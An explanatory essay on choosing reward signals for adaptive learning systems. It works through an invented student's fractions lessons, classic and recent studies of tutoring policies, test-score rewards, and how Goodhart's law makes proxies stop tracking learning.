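# Choosing Reward Signals for Adaptive Learning Systems: Clicks, Correct Answers and Estimated Skill Gain

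## How an adaptive learning system chooses the next activity

An adaptive learning system is software that chooses each student's next activity using data about that student or about earlier students. The activity may be an exercise, a video, a worked example or a hint. Researchers have built such systems for subjects including arithmetic, reading, foreign vocabulary and school science.

Each of these systems needs a goal that a computer can calculate. Designers want students to gain lasting knowledge that they can use without help. Checking for this requires a test days or weeks later, but the system has to choose the next exercise within a second or two. Designers therefore have the software maximise something it can measure sooner, such as clicks, correct answers or a rise in an estimate of the student's skill.

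### One decision in a fractions course

Ruth, an invented student, is ten and halfway through a course on fractions. The designers have divided the course into skills, each a unit of knowledge that a set of exercises is meant to practise. The technical literature calls these units "knowledge components". The two skills that matter today are finding equivalent fractions (1/2 = 3/6) and adding fractions with different denominators.

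The system logs which exercises Ruth does, whether she gets them right, how long she takes and which hints she opens. It uses her sequence of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that she knows each skill, a method called knowledge tracing. The current estimates are 0.93 for equivalence and 0.40 for addition.

The system can now offer an equivalence exercise, an addition exercise or a short video on common denominators. It picks the addition exercise 1/2 + 1/3. Ruth adds the numerators and the denominators and types 2/5. The system records a wrong answer after 21 seconds and lowers the addition estimate to 0.26. It logs a reward of 0, because this system gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then chooses the next activity.

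The system chose the addition exercise by applying its policy, the rule that maps information about a student to the next activity, to Ruth's estimates. The reward is the number the system is designed to maximize. The target is what the designers want, which for Ruth would be adding fractions correctly on paper next month, without hints. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the target. Here the proxy is a right answer, but Ruth may learn a good deal from correcting her wrong answer of 2/5 and nothing from an exercise she could already do.

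Designers at the CK-12 Foundation, a US non-profit that offers free school materials and an online science tutor, faced the same problem. They wanted to promote students' knowledge and engagement but could not observe either directly through the website. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team instead listed seven measures it could compute from the log, including a right answer on the second attempt, ten right answers in the session and the student's own confidence rating at the end.

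### Three designs, by how far ahead they look

The simplest design is a recommender, which ranks the available activities by a prediction about the student and offers those at the top. Suppose the system expects Ruth to get an equivalence exercise right with probability 0.85 and an addition exercise with probability 0.48. If it ranks by expected success, she gets equivalence. Many educational recommenders rank by knowledge gap instead, as Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniER*, a benchmark for exercise recommendation. The gap is one minus the student's estimated skill. Ruth's gap is 0.07 for equivalence and 0.60 for addition, so she gets addition. This ranking tends to keep offering the weakest skill, so some designers add a second step that re-sorts the list for variety. Neither ranking includes an estimate of how much Ruth would learn from an activity.

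A bandit algorithm learns from experience which activity currently earns the highest reward. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler who does not know which machine pays best has to spend some money trying them all (exploration) before betting mostly on the best one (exploitation). *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) replaces the gambler with a teacher and the machines with learning activities. Its system gives each activity a score that fades with time and rises with each new reward. It picks most activities with probability proportional to their scores and a fixed share at random, within limits that a teaching expert sets.

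In one of Clement and colleagues' two algorithms, the reward is the recent change in a student's success rate, a measure of learning progress that they call a proxy for the skills acquired. Suppose that, of Ruth's last eight addition answers, one of the first four was right and three of the last four were. Her success rate has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, so addition earns 0.5. She got all eight equivalence answers right, so equivalence earns 0 and the bandit shifts towards addition. The reward for addition will also fall to 0 once she keeps getting everything right. It would be 0 if she kept getting everything wrong too, so the reward alone cannot distinguish a student who has finished learning a skill from one who is stuck.

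Some bandits look for the activity that works best on average, while contextual bandits also use facts about the individual student. Schmucker and colleagues tried both in the CK-12 tutor, which could respond to a wrong answer with a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or some other help. They first assigned help at random, through more than 23.8 million requests, and then chose the help with the best results for each question. They found that this improved outcomes in live use. However, the effects of a given hint often differed too little between students for a contextual policy to beat a good policy that treated everyone alike.

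A contextual bandit can also learn from old logs. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) place students and exercises on one scale, so that the chance of a right answer depends only on the student's proficiency minus the exercise's difficulty. A right answer earns the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise in the collection, and a wrong answer earns 0. The best choice is therefore a hard exercise that the student still has a fair chance of solving. The paper describes this reward as a proxy for learning gains, not a direct measure of them.

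Their formula takes the easiest exercise as its zero point. As a side effect, this detail of the reward can greatly change which difficulty the formula favours. With the range of difficulties in their dataset from the ASSISTments homework platform, it favours exercises that a student at 0 on the scale would get right about 47% of the time. With the wider range in their dataset from the digital-skills platform Pix, the figure for the same student is about 73%, solely because the easiest exercise is different.

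Reinforcement learning looks furthest ahead because it plans over a sequence of activities. Suppose that Ruth cannot yet add fractions, that each addition exercise has a 10% chance of teaching her, and that the video would raise this to 40% for every exercise after it. If there is time for only one activity, the exercise is the better choice because the video alone teaches her no addition. A system that looks only one step ahead makes this choice every time, so it never shows the video. But if there is time for three activities, the video followed by two exercises gives her a 64% chance of learning the skill (1 − 0.6²), compared with 27% for three exercises (1 − 0.9³).

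Cheng and colleagues compared 18 methods, some that rank single exercises and some that plan a path, and the path planners did better overall. On a score where 0 means no change in estimated knowledge, the best ranker averaged 0.03 and RLTutor, a reinforcement-learning method, averaged 0.26. However, the students were simulated, and the score was the gain in a knowledge-tracing estimate, which is close to what many path planners are designed to maximise. The result is good evidence that planning raises the estimate, but it leaves open whether planning raises children's knowledge.

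### Decision processes, and why knowledge is only partly observable

To plan, a system needs a formal description of the situation. The usual one is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- States are the situations the student can be in. With two skills there are four: Ruth knows neither, only equivalence, only addition, or both.
- Actions are the activities on offer.
- Transitions give the probability of each next state, for every state and action. An addition exercise might move Ruth from "only equivalence" to "both" with probability 0.2 and otherwise leave her where she was.
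- The reward attaches a number to taking an action in a state.
- The horizon is the number of decisions, say the twelve activities that fit into a lesson.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon. Many algorithms find it by estimating, for each state and action, the total reward to expect from then on, often with a discount that gives later rewards less weight. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026), the state is the learner's condition before an interaction, the action is the item to recommend, and the reward is the immediate learning gain.

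*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) describes one example, a reading app for German primary schools. The state consisted of six features: the difficulty of the game, the help already given on the current word, the help given in the session, the child's mistakes, the child's reaction time, and how much the child liked the app, as marked on a slider. After a wrong answer, the app could encourage the child, give a hint or show the solution. If the next answer was right, it earned a reward, which was reduced for earlier mistakes.

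The app's five-week trial involved 56 pupils, some of whom used a version with a fixed, expert-designed feedback schedule. The learning version collected more reward per child in class than in its training on old data (73 against 52). That comparison is weak because the rewards are never negative, so their total grows with the number of answers. Reading scores improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The policy had not settled by the end, so the trial does not show what a fully trained version would have done.

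The six features don't include the child's reading ability, which no log could contain. Ruth's knowledge is hidden too, since she may know how to add fractions but mistype the answer, or not know how and guess correctly. The system has to infer her state from her answers, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it after every answer. Ruth's 0.93 and 0.40 summarize such probabilities. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is a small model of this kind, in which a student either knows a skill or does not and has fixed chances of learning, guessing and slipping.

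Exact planning soon requires a lot of computation. Twenty skills, each either known or unknown, already have more than a million possible combinations. *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972) describes a program for teaching German vocabulary that planned only one trial ahead, because the full plan took too long to compute even on a large computer. Simulations suggested that this came close to the best policy for several simple models of learning.

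### The objective is a separate choice

Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford, listed four things that a designer must specify before deriving the best way to teach:

1. a model of the learning process;
2. the instructional actions that are allowed;
3. the objectives of instruction;
4. a scale that puts costs on the actions and payoffs on reaching the objectives.

The model supplies the states and transitions of a decision process, and the objectives and the scale supply the reward. The model is a separate item on the list because even a perfectly accurate model of learning would not determine what the teaching should achieve.

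Atkinson's example was a first-grade class sharing a fixed number of hours on a computer reading program. An equation predicted each child's end-of-year score from their time on the program. Each extra hour raised the predicted score by less than the one before, and the gains shrank at a different rate for each child. Atkinson then worked out how to divide the hours under four objectives and compared each plan with giving every child equal time.

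Maximising the class average raised the predicted average by 15% and the variance of the scores by roughly the same percentage, because the fast learners pulled ahead. Minimising the variance cut it by 12% but lowered the average. Maximising the number of children at grade level cut the variance by 10% and also lowered the average. The fourth objective, which Atkinson preferred, was to raise the average without letting the variance exceed what it would have been with no computer at all. It raised the average by 8% and reduced variability by 6%. These figures are predictions, because no school had yet tried any of the plans. All four plans used the same class and equation, but which children got the most computer time depended on the objective.

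The best choice of activity also depends on the model of how students learn. In *An Approach to the Psychology of Instruction*, Atkinson and Paulson (1972) compared models while keeping the same objective, the highest score on a final test. If every presentation of a word cuts the chance of an error by a constant factor, the best policy is to present the words that the student has seen least often. If the student learns each word all at once or not at all, the best policy is to present the words that the student is least likely to know. Atkinson and Paulson also warned that a model may describe ordinary data very well and still fail when someone uses it to optimise teaching, because the new procedure can magnify errors that nobody had noticed.

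Ruth's two skills show how a change of reward alone can reverse a decision. The example starts just before she typed 2/5 and assumes there is time for one more exercise. In the model for both skills, a student who does not know the skill has a 20% chance of guessing the answer and a 20% chance of learning from the exercise, and a student who knows it slips 10% of the time. One possible reward is the number of skills whose estimates newly pass 0.95, a common mastery threshold, at which a system treats a skill as learned. Another is the number of additional skills that Ruth actually knows.

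| | Equivalence exercise | Addition exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a right answer | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Estimate after a right answer | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Estimate after a wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Expected reward for passing 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Expected reward for skills actually known | 0.014 | 0.12 |

A system with the threshold reward gives Ruth the equivalence exercise because it will probably raise her equivalence estimate above the threshold, while one addition exercise cannot do the same for addition. Most of the rise in the equivalence estimate, from 0.93 to 0.99, comes from better information about what Ruth already knew. A system with the other reward gives her the addition exercise, where she is over eight times as likely to learn something new. In a longer lesson, both systems might well have her practise both skills, but the threshold reward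 would still give no credit for raising a hard skill from 0.10 to 0.60.

Nobody can log how many skills Ruth actually knows. The model calculates the 0.12 in the table, so that figure is only as good as the model's assumptions about guessing, slipping and learning.

In practice, designers reward one of three kinds of proxy, or a mixture of them. Some reward engagement, meaning observable use of the system, such as clicks, minutes spent, completed items and return visits. Others reward correct answers. The rest reward estimated skill gain, which is the rise in a knowledge-tracing estimate after an activity.

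## What counts as learning, and rewarding it directly

Testing students is the only way to find out whether rewarding clicks, correct answers or skill estimates leads to lasting knowledge, and the result depends on when they take the test and what it covers. Some designers have used the test scores themselves as the reward.

### Performance, retention and transfer

Ruth gets eight addition exercises right in a row. Psychologists call this performance, which Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define as temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that are observable during or immediately after practice. They define learning as relatively permanent changes, which show up later as retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or skills over weeks, months or years. Transfer means applying them wherever they are relevant, including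 in tasks that do not look like the practice exercises.

A retention test for Ruth would give her similar sums next month. In a transfer test, she might have to work out how much of a chocolate bar is left after one friend eats a third of it and another eats a quarter, without being told to add fractions. A quiz at the end of Tuesday's lesson would still measure performance, even though it looks like a test. The target also requires Ruth to manage without help, so answers she gives with a hint or an AI assistant are weak evidence that she has met it.

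The distinction goes back to experiments in which animals and people learned a good deal without showing it. Soderstrom and Bjork describe one from 1930, in which the psychologists Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and the third found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never got food. As soon as the food appeared, the third group's errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had found food from the start, which showed that they had already been learning the maze.

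People also keep learning after their performance has stopped improving. In a 1929 study, Krueger had participants study lists of words until they could recall every one. Half then stopped, and the rest continued until they had done twice as many trials. Those who continued remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. A reward based on the change in a student's success rate, like the one in Clement and colleagues' bandit, would have been zero throughout the extra study.

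The way a teacher spaces practice can even push performance and learning in opposite directions. Doing the same thing over and over usually gives better results in the short term than spreading the practice out, but worse results in the long term. When the British postal service commissioned a study of how its workers should learn to type the new postcodes, those who practised for less time per day, over more days, learned the keystrokes more effectively.

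Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that people often learn the most in the conditions in which they make the most errors. Rewarding wrong answers would not be a sound way to use this finding, because students who are lost also make many errors. Asking students how much they have learned is unreliable too. The review covers research in which learners judged their learning by their performance during practice, and sometimes preferred the conditions that taught them less.

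### Mixed practice in seventh-grade mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and simple tasks such as word lists. In 2020, Doug Rohrer and colleagues published a trial conducted in ordinary mathematics lessons, with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 classes. It compared blocked practice, in which an assignment consists of many problems on one skill, with interleaved practice, in which problems on different skills alternate.

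The researchers randomly assigned each class to mostly blocked or mostly interleaved practice. Both groups worked on the same problems, so only the arrangement differed. A month after the last assignment, the students took an unannounced test. IES, the US government institute that funded the work, reports average scores of 61% for the interleaved group and 38% for the blocked group.

The difference is 0.83 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the interleaved group did better than about 80% of the blocked group. The What Works Clearinghouse, the same institute's rating service, gave the trial its top rating in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020) because few classes or students were missing from the results.

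Blocked practice lets students skip a step that the test requires, which is choosing a method. If all twelve problems on a page need a common denominator, Ruth can find one every time without asking whether the problem calls for it. In a mixed assignment, she has to decide what kind of problem it is before she can solve it. Mixing also spreads each skill over more days, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of choosing a method from the benefit of spacing.

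An adaptive learning system controls the order of practice, which is what the researchers varied. If the system is rewarded for the next right answer, that reward favors keeping Ruth on one kind of problem while she is getting them right, and the system's log would not show the harm to her learning a month later.

### Atkinson's German vocabulary experiment

The trial compared two arrangements that the researchers had fixed in advance. An adaptive system instead has to choose an order for each student as it goes along. Atkinson built one that chose the order to improve students' scores on a later test.

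Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, reports an experiment with 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German. They spent about two hours learning 84 German nouns and returned a week later for a test on all of them. They knew about the test and that they should try to do as well as possible on it, but Atkinson told them not to rehearse during the week.

The nouns came in seven lists of twelve. On each trial a projector showed one list. The student had about ten seconds to look it over, then tried to translate one word from it and saw the correct translation. A trial lasted 20 seconds and the session had 336 of them, enough for an average of four per word. Thirty students worked under each of four rules for picking the word:

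- The computer picked at random.
- The student picked, with the advice that it was best to practise words they did not yet know.
- The computer picked with the help of a memory model that treated all words as equally difficult.
- The computer picked with the same model, but with a separate estimate of difficulty for each word.

In the model, a student knows a word permanently, knows it temporarily or does not know it. Students always translate a word correctly if they know it, even temporarily, and never if they do not. Practising an unknown word may make it known temporarily or permanently, and practising a temporarily known word may make it permanent. A student can also forget a temporarily known word, but only after making a mistake on another word, because learning that other word can interfere with the temporarily known one.

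The model describes each word with five numbers: three for the effects of practice, one for forgetting and one for the chance that the student already knew the word. Atkinson estimated them from an earlier group of students who had practised in random order. The simpler version of the model used the same five numbers for every word, while the fuller version used a separate set for each word, 420 numbers in all.

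Atkinson wanted students to get as many words as possible right on the delayed test. To turn this into a goal for the session, he assumed that students would still know all the permanent words after a week and would have forgotten all the temporary ones. On every trial, the computer therefore picked the word most likely to become permanent on that trial.

Three words from one of the lists, with invented probabilities, show how the rule works. Practice makes a temporary word permanent 40% of the time and an unknown word permanent 15% of the time.

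| | Kamera (camera) | Anzug (suit) | Gipfel (summit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows it permanently | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Student knows it temporarily | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Student does not know it | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a right answer | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance that it becomes permanent now | 0.04 | 0.285 | 0.175 |

A system that rewards right answers would choose *Kamera*, which this student hardly needs to practise. A recommender that targets the largest knowledge gap would choose *Gipfel*. Atkinson's rule chooses *Anzug*, which the student probably knows but is likely to forget within the week.

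The groups finished the delayed test in exactly the reverse of their order during the session.

| Rule for picking words | Rank by right answers during the session | Right a week later | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 38% | |
| Model, all words equally difficult | 2 | 54% | 42% |
| Student's choice | 3 | 58% | 53% |
| Model, separate difficulties | 4 | 79% | 108% |

Students learned about 32 of the 84 words (38%) under random order, about half as many as the 66 (79%) they learned under the best rule. Yet anyone who had judged the four rules by right answers during the session would have picked random order.

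Some of the reversal occurred because the fuller model kept giving students words they had not mastered, so they made many mistakes, while students in the random group spent part of their time on words they already knew. A success rate is a poor measure of what students know when the policy chooses the questions, so the first group's low scores during the session do not show that they knew less at that point. Atkinson remarked elsewhere that so many errors went against a widely accepted principle of programmed instruction at the time.

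The experiment also shows that a rule's success depends on its model as well as its goal. Both computer rules pursued the same goal, but the one that treated all words as equally difficult did slightly worse than students choosing for themselves. The rule that accounted for differences in difficulty did much better than the simpler one. Atkinson argued strongly against leaving students in full control and called the learner "not a particularly effective decision maker", but that description is fair only when students are compared with the rule that accounted for difficulty.

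The computer maximised the estimated chance that a student had permanently learned a word, not the score on the delayed test. The test, given a week later, showed that this estimate was a good one to maximise. The evidence covers only retention, since students translated the same words in the same direction. The model suits a task made up of separate facts, and it leaves out the passage of time during the session, which later models of memory include to predict recall.

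### Turning two test scores into a gain

If a delayed test is the better measure, a designer might reward the test score instead of the proxies. A score at the end of a course doesn't measure learning by itself, because some students knew much of the material at the start. The usual solution is to test students before and after the course.

The plain difference between the two scores puts strong students at a disadvantage, since somebody who starts with 9 out of 10 can gain only one point. Researchers therefore often use the normalised learning gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieves:

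normalised learning gain = (post − pre) / (max − pre)

Here *pre* and *post* are the scores before and after, and *max* is the highest possible score. A student who goes from 2 to 5 out of 10 improves by three of a possible eight points, so the gain is 0.375. A student who drops from 9 to 8 loses one point when only one more was available, so the gain is −1. The two students' combined score rose by two points, but their average gain is −0.31.

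The problem is the denominator, which shrinks as the starting score rises. One more or one fewer correct answer changes the result by 0.125 for the student who started with 2, but by 1, eight times as much, for the student who started with 9. For a student who started with 10, the formula divides by zero.

Luck alone can produce a large normalised gain. A student might have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly and learn nothing between two ten-question tests. If this student scores 9 on the first test, the normalised gain is 1 with a probability of 35%, 0 with a probability of 39%, and −1 or lower with a probability of 26%. Averaging over many such students does not remove the error, because the calculation excludes those who score 10 on the first test, whose scores could only have stayed the same or fallen. The remaining students have an average gain of about 0.22 despite learning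 nothing.

A reader of a report on a finished course can allow for this by also looking at the raw scores, but a system in training receives only the reward. Students who started near the top would change its estimates the most, and much of that change would be noise.

### One score for many decisions

Even with a better formula, the main practical difficulty would be that test scores are scarce and late. Atkinson's students each gave 336 answers in two hours, while a reward based on the delayed test would have produced one number per student, a week after the last decision. By then, the score could only improve the choices made for later students.

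The single number also has to cover every decision the system made, and working out which ones deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Shen (2018) notes in *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* that the later a reward arrives, the harder it is to trace to particular actions, but that quick improvements in performance may not lead to long-term learning.

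Suppose that watching Ruth's video on common denominators raises a student's final score by 0.1 questions on average. Prior knowledge, the rest of the course and luck also affect scores, which have a standard deviation of 2 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the video's effect at the usual significance level, a designer would need about 6,300 students who watched it and 6,300 who did not. If a short quiz right after the video could detect the same effect with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 390 students in each group would be enough, but the quiz would measure performance rather than learning.

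A longer test gives a less noisy reward, but it also leaves students less time to practice during the lesson. Answering the questions is itself a form of practice, so a test given before the course can change the skill it is meant to measure.

Another problem is that students who leave before the final test have no score. Suppose 100 students start under each of two policies. Under the first, 90 finish and gain 2 points on average. Under the second, the weakest students give up, and the 60 who finish gain 2.5 points on average. A reward that averages over the finishers favours the second policy, although its finishers gained 150 points in total and the first policy's gained 180. Designers can count a missing score as a loss, but they then have to choose the size of that loss without guidance from the test data.

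### Immediate and delayed rewards in a logic tutor

Researchers have nevertheless trained policies on test results. Shen describes an early success by Min Chi and colleagues (2011) with Cordillera, a tutor that teaches college physics by talking with students in ordinary language. Chi's team first had the tutor make random decisions with real students, then used the records to learn a policy from a delayed reward. The new policy led to significantly higher normalised learning gains than the earlier policies.

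Shen's 2019 dissertation, *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, which Chi supervised, compares a delayed reward with an immediate one in Deep Thought, a program in which undergraduates at North Carolina State University construct logical proofs. Before each new problem, the program decides whether students should solve it themselves or study a worked example. The problems form six levels, and students solve the last one on each level without help, as a short test scored from 0 to 100.

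The training data came from 306 students for whom the program had made this choice at random. They worked through an average of about 24 problems in a little over five hours. Shen used the level scores to define two rewards:

- The immediate reward was the current level's score minus the previous level's score.
- The delayed reward was the score on level 6 minus the score on level 1.

If a student quit, the last problem they attempted received a reward of −300, three times the largest possible drop in a level score. The reward signal therefore gave heavy weight to keeping students in the program.

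The five changes from one level to the next add up to the change from level 1 to level 6, so the two rewards favour the same overall result and differ mainly in timing. Even so, they produced nearly opposite teaching styles. The policy from the immediate reward had 65 rules calling for a worked example and 21 calling for solving the problem, while the policy from the delayed reward had 18 and 48, respectively. The two policies also used different facts about the student, because Shen's method selected those facts separately for each reward.

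In autumn 2016, Shen randomly assigned 106 students to one of these policies or to random choices, and 94 finished. The outcome was their score on a later in-class exam. Random choice is a fairly strong baseline here, since a worked example and a problem are both reasonable to offer.

| | Immediate reward | Delayed reward | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 34 | 33 | 27 |
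| Average exam score | 87.5 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| Average in the slower half | 91.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |
| Average in the faster half | 83.3 | 92.4 | 88.8 |

Across all students, the differences were not statistically significant. Shen then split the students by how quickly they had responded on level 1. In the slower half, the immediate reward did significantly better than random choices after adjustment for level 1 scores, while the delayed reward did not.

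Shen concludes that immediate rewards are more effective, but the evidence for this is weak. A direct comparison of the two policies among the slower students gave a p-value of 0.75, so the data do not show that either was better. The choice of subgroup is also a problem, because in an experiment the year before, the faster students had seemed to benefit from a learned policy. When researchers choose after each experiment which half counts as sensitive to the teaching, they are more likely to find an effect by chance.

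The results fit the general account of credit assignment, in which a reward that arrives sooner makes a policy easier to learn. But with only 12 to 18 slower students in each group, they could hardly establish it.

### A change in test score as the reward

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, included students' improvement between two tests directly in the reward. Their system taught a short online course in linear algebra to Amazon employees. The course covered three skills, each with a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question, for a total of twelve activities of about five minutes each. Students answered six test questions, did the activities the system assigned, and then answered the same six questions. They did not see their results from the first test until they had finished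 the second.

Over a whole course, the reward adds up to:

reward = 1 + (questions wrong on the first test and right on the second) − 0.2 × (activities assigned)

If a student improves on three questions after five activities, the system receives a reward of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If the same improvement comes after all twelve activities, the reward is 1.6. Each activity reduces the reward by 0.2, so it is worth assigning only if it produces an extra right answer for at least one student in five.

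The system received this total in stages. It gained one point each time it assigned an activity, and after the final test it lost 1.2 points for each activity it had assigned. Bassen and colleagues had found with simulated students that this timing led the system to try longer and more varied courses early on, so that the first real students would not suffer from a barely trained policy.

The formula counts a question only if the student's answer improves. Bassen and colleagues chose this so that lucky guesses on the first test and slips on the second would not disturb the training, and the system learned faster and more consistently with it. However, a student who guesses all six answers on both tests, with a 50% chance of getting each right, will appear to improve on 1.5 questions on average. An activity that clears up one question but confuses the student about another also gets the same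 reward as one that only clears up the first.

As written, the formula deducts for activities only after the final test, so a student who quits after ten activities produces a total reward of 10. A student who finishes produces at most 6.8, for six improved answers after a single activity. A system trained on unfinished records with this formula would be rewarded for assigning activities until students quit. Bassen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losing students in a future version.

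The trial enrolled 1,987 people. The researchers assigned 95% of them to the learning system because it needed data. That left 91 people who did all twelve activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 who chose their own path.

Students taught by the learning system did fewer activities than those who followed the fixed order, but improved more. They also did fewer activities than students who chose for themselves, and fewer of them dropped out, but the improvement in test scores was not significantly different. Dropouts may partly explain why the self-directed students did well, since those who stayed to take the final test were perhaps more motivated.

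How the policy changed during the trial is more informative than these comparisons. The system assigned about ten activities per student at its peak and about four by the end, while the average improvement on the test stayed level. It learned to get the same result with less teaching, which the 0.2 penalty encouraged and which is useful for busy adults taking an optional course. But this is not evidence that rewarding test scores raises them beyond what the system achieved early on, when it was nearly untrained.

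The trial also shows how much data such a reward needs, even for a small course. On simulated students, the algorithm the team used took hundreds of steps to improve its decisions, while another they tried took tens of thousands. The course had only twelve possible activities, yet after nearly two thousand people it was still unclear whether the policy had settled. A year of school mathematics would probably need far more data, because it has hundreds of activities and the final test comes months after the first of them.

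### A test is also a proxy

Ten questions on adding fractions represent all the sums Ruth might meet later. The test works well as long as nobody chooses her exercises with those ten questions in mind. Once her score is the reward, the system will favour whatever raises it. If the test contains 1/2 + 1/3 and 1/3 + 1/4, the system can raise her score by drilling halves, thirds and quarters, and Ruth may still be unable to work out 3/5 + 2/7. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as blood pressure that researchers use in place of patients' health.

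The linear algebra course was open to this kind of narrowing. Its reward came from the same six questions every time, and the trained system concentrated on four of the twelve activities. Two of the four covered the same topic, a way of measuring the length of a vector. Bassen and colleagues suggest that these four may have had the largest effect on test scores. They could have taught the material best or simply covered what was on the six-question test, and finding out which would require a second test with different questions.

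The timing of the test also matters. Students answered the final questions at the end of a course of at most 90 minutes, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition the reward measured improvement in performance, not necessarily learning. A policy could earn a high reward by showing students a method just before the test, even if they forgot it within a week. Shen's level scores have the same weakness, although the exam used to evaluate the policies was given later, in class.

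A test is still a better measure of learning than a count of clicks, because a student has to know something to answer an unfamiliar question without help. Designers can make it harder for a system to narrow its teaching to the test by drawing new questions from a large pool each time, including problems that look different from the exercises. Delaying the test makes this harder still, because whatever students forget in a month no longer counts. But these measures also make the test longer, noisier or later, and those are the problems that lead designers to look for a faster reward.

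Atkinson and Shen both kept the final test out of the reward and used it only to judge the result. Atkinson's system learned from a memory model and Shen's from short tests inside the program, both of which gave quicker feedback. The policies were never rewarded for answers to the final questions, so they could not adapt to those questions in particular. Shen's final test was an exam the students already had to take for their course, so it took no time away from practice.

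## How a proxy stops tracking its goal

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlated with the target in past data. For example, students who got more exercises right in last year's course may also have done better in the exam. But that correlation comes from students taught under last year's policy. A system that maximises right answers will teach differently, so the correlation may no longer hold.

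In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: selecting on noise, leaving the range where the correlation held, acting on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, and people gaming the measure. The paper's classroom examples are hypothetical and the ones below are invented, so they show how each failure works but not how often it happens.

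### Picking a winner from noisy measurements

Suppose a designer wants the best of twenty activities on common denominators. The activities' true gains, relative to the average activity, have a standard deviation of 1. A short quiz measures each gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, because only a few students have tried each activity. The system picks the activity with the highest measured gain.

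The measured gains vary for both reasons, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The largest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain averages 1.87 × 2.24, or about 4.2. True differences make up a fifth of the variance, 1/(1 + 4), so on average only a fifth of the winner's lead is real.

| Search | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
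|---|---|---|
| 20 activities, error 2 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| 20 activities, error 1 (four times as many students) | 2.6 | 1.32 |
| 200 activities, error 2 | 6.1 | 1.23 |
| 20 activities, no error | 1.87 | 1.87 |

This case wastes effort but does no harm. The winning activity falls short of the expected gain of 4.2, and in nearly one search in five it is worse than the average activity. Over many searches, though, it beats a random choice by an average of 0.84. Searching through 200 activities raises the true gain further, but also widens the gap between measured and true gain from 3.3 to 4.9.

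*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction multiplies every measured gain by 0.2. The winner stays the same because all twenty activities have the same error, but the correction can change the winner when some activities have more data than others. For example, an activity measured at 3 with an error of 2 has an expected true gain of 0.6, while one measured at 1.5 with an error of 0.5 has an expected true gain of 1.2.

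That reassurance depends on the kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that selecting by a proxy can become useless or even harmful when errors are occasionally enormous. A faulty answer key that marks every response right might give an activity a measured gain of 50. The system will pick an activity with such a fault whenever there is one. If these faults are equally common in good and bad activities, the chosen activity's true gain will be no better than average.

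A proxy's errors do more damage when the largest ones occur on the worst activities, such as an exercise that accidentally displays its own answer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of this type in which increasingly strict selection on the proxy drives the goal down to its minimum value. Some errors also do not average out with more students. For example, a knowledge-tracing model with the wrong guess rate repeats its mistake with every student.

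A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that selecting on noise does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection has some merit, because in the twenty-activity example the relation between measured and true gain never changes, and the system only selects from the end of the range where the two differ most.

### Three ways to leave students worse off

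With the other three mechanisms, students can end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

Suppose pupils at a school do between 5 and 15 exercises a day, and those who do more learn more. If the true gain in test points from *n* daily exercises is 0.6*n* − 0.01*n*², pupils gain 2.75 points from 5 exercises and 6.75 from 15. A straight line through those two values is within 0.25 points of the true gain anywhere between 5 and 15 exercises. If a system used that line to raise the workload from 15 exercises a day to 60, the predicted gain would be 24.75 points, but the true gain would be 0 because exhaustion would cancel the whole benefit.

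In that example, one formula always holds, but the designer's simplified version fails outside the range of the data. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relation itself changes at some point. For example, among students who get 40% to 80% of their exercises right, a higher success rate may go with more learning, but a system can push the rate close to 100% by assigning exercises students can already do. *Embedded Agency* describes failures outside the observed range as harder to anticipate than noise because they often occur without warning.

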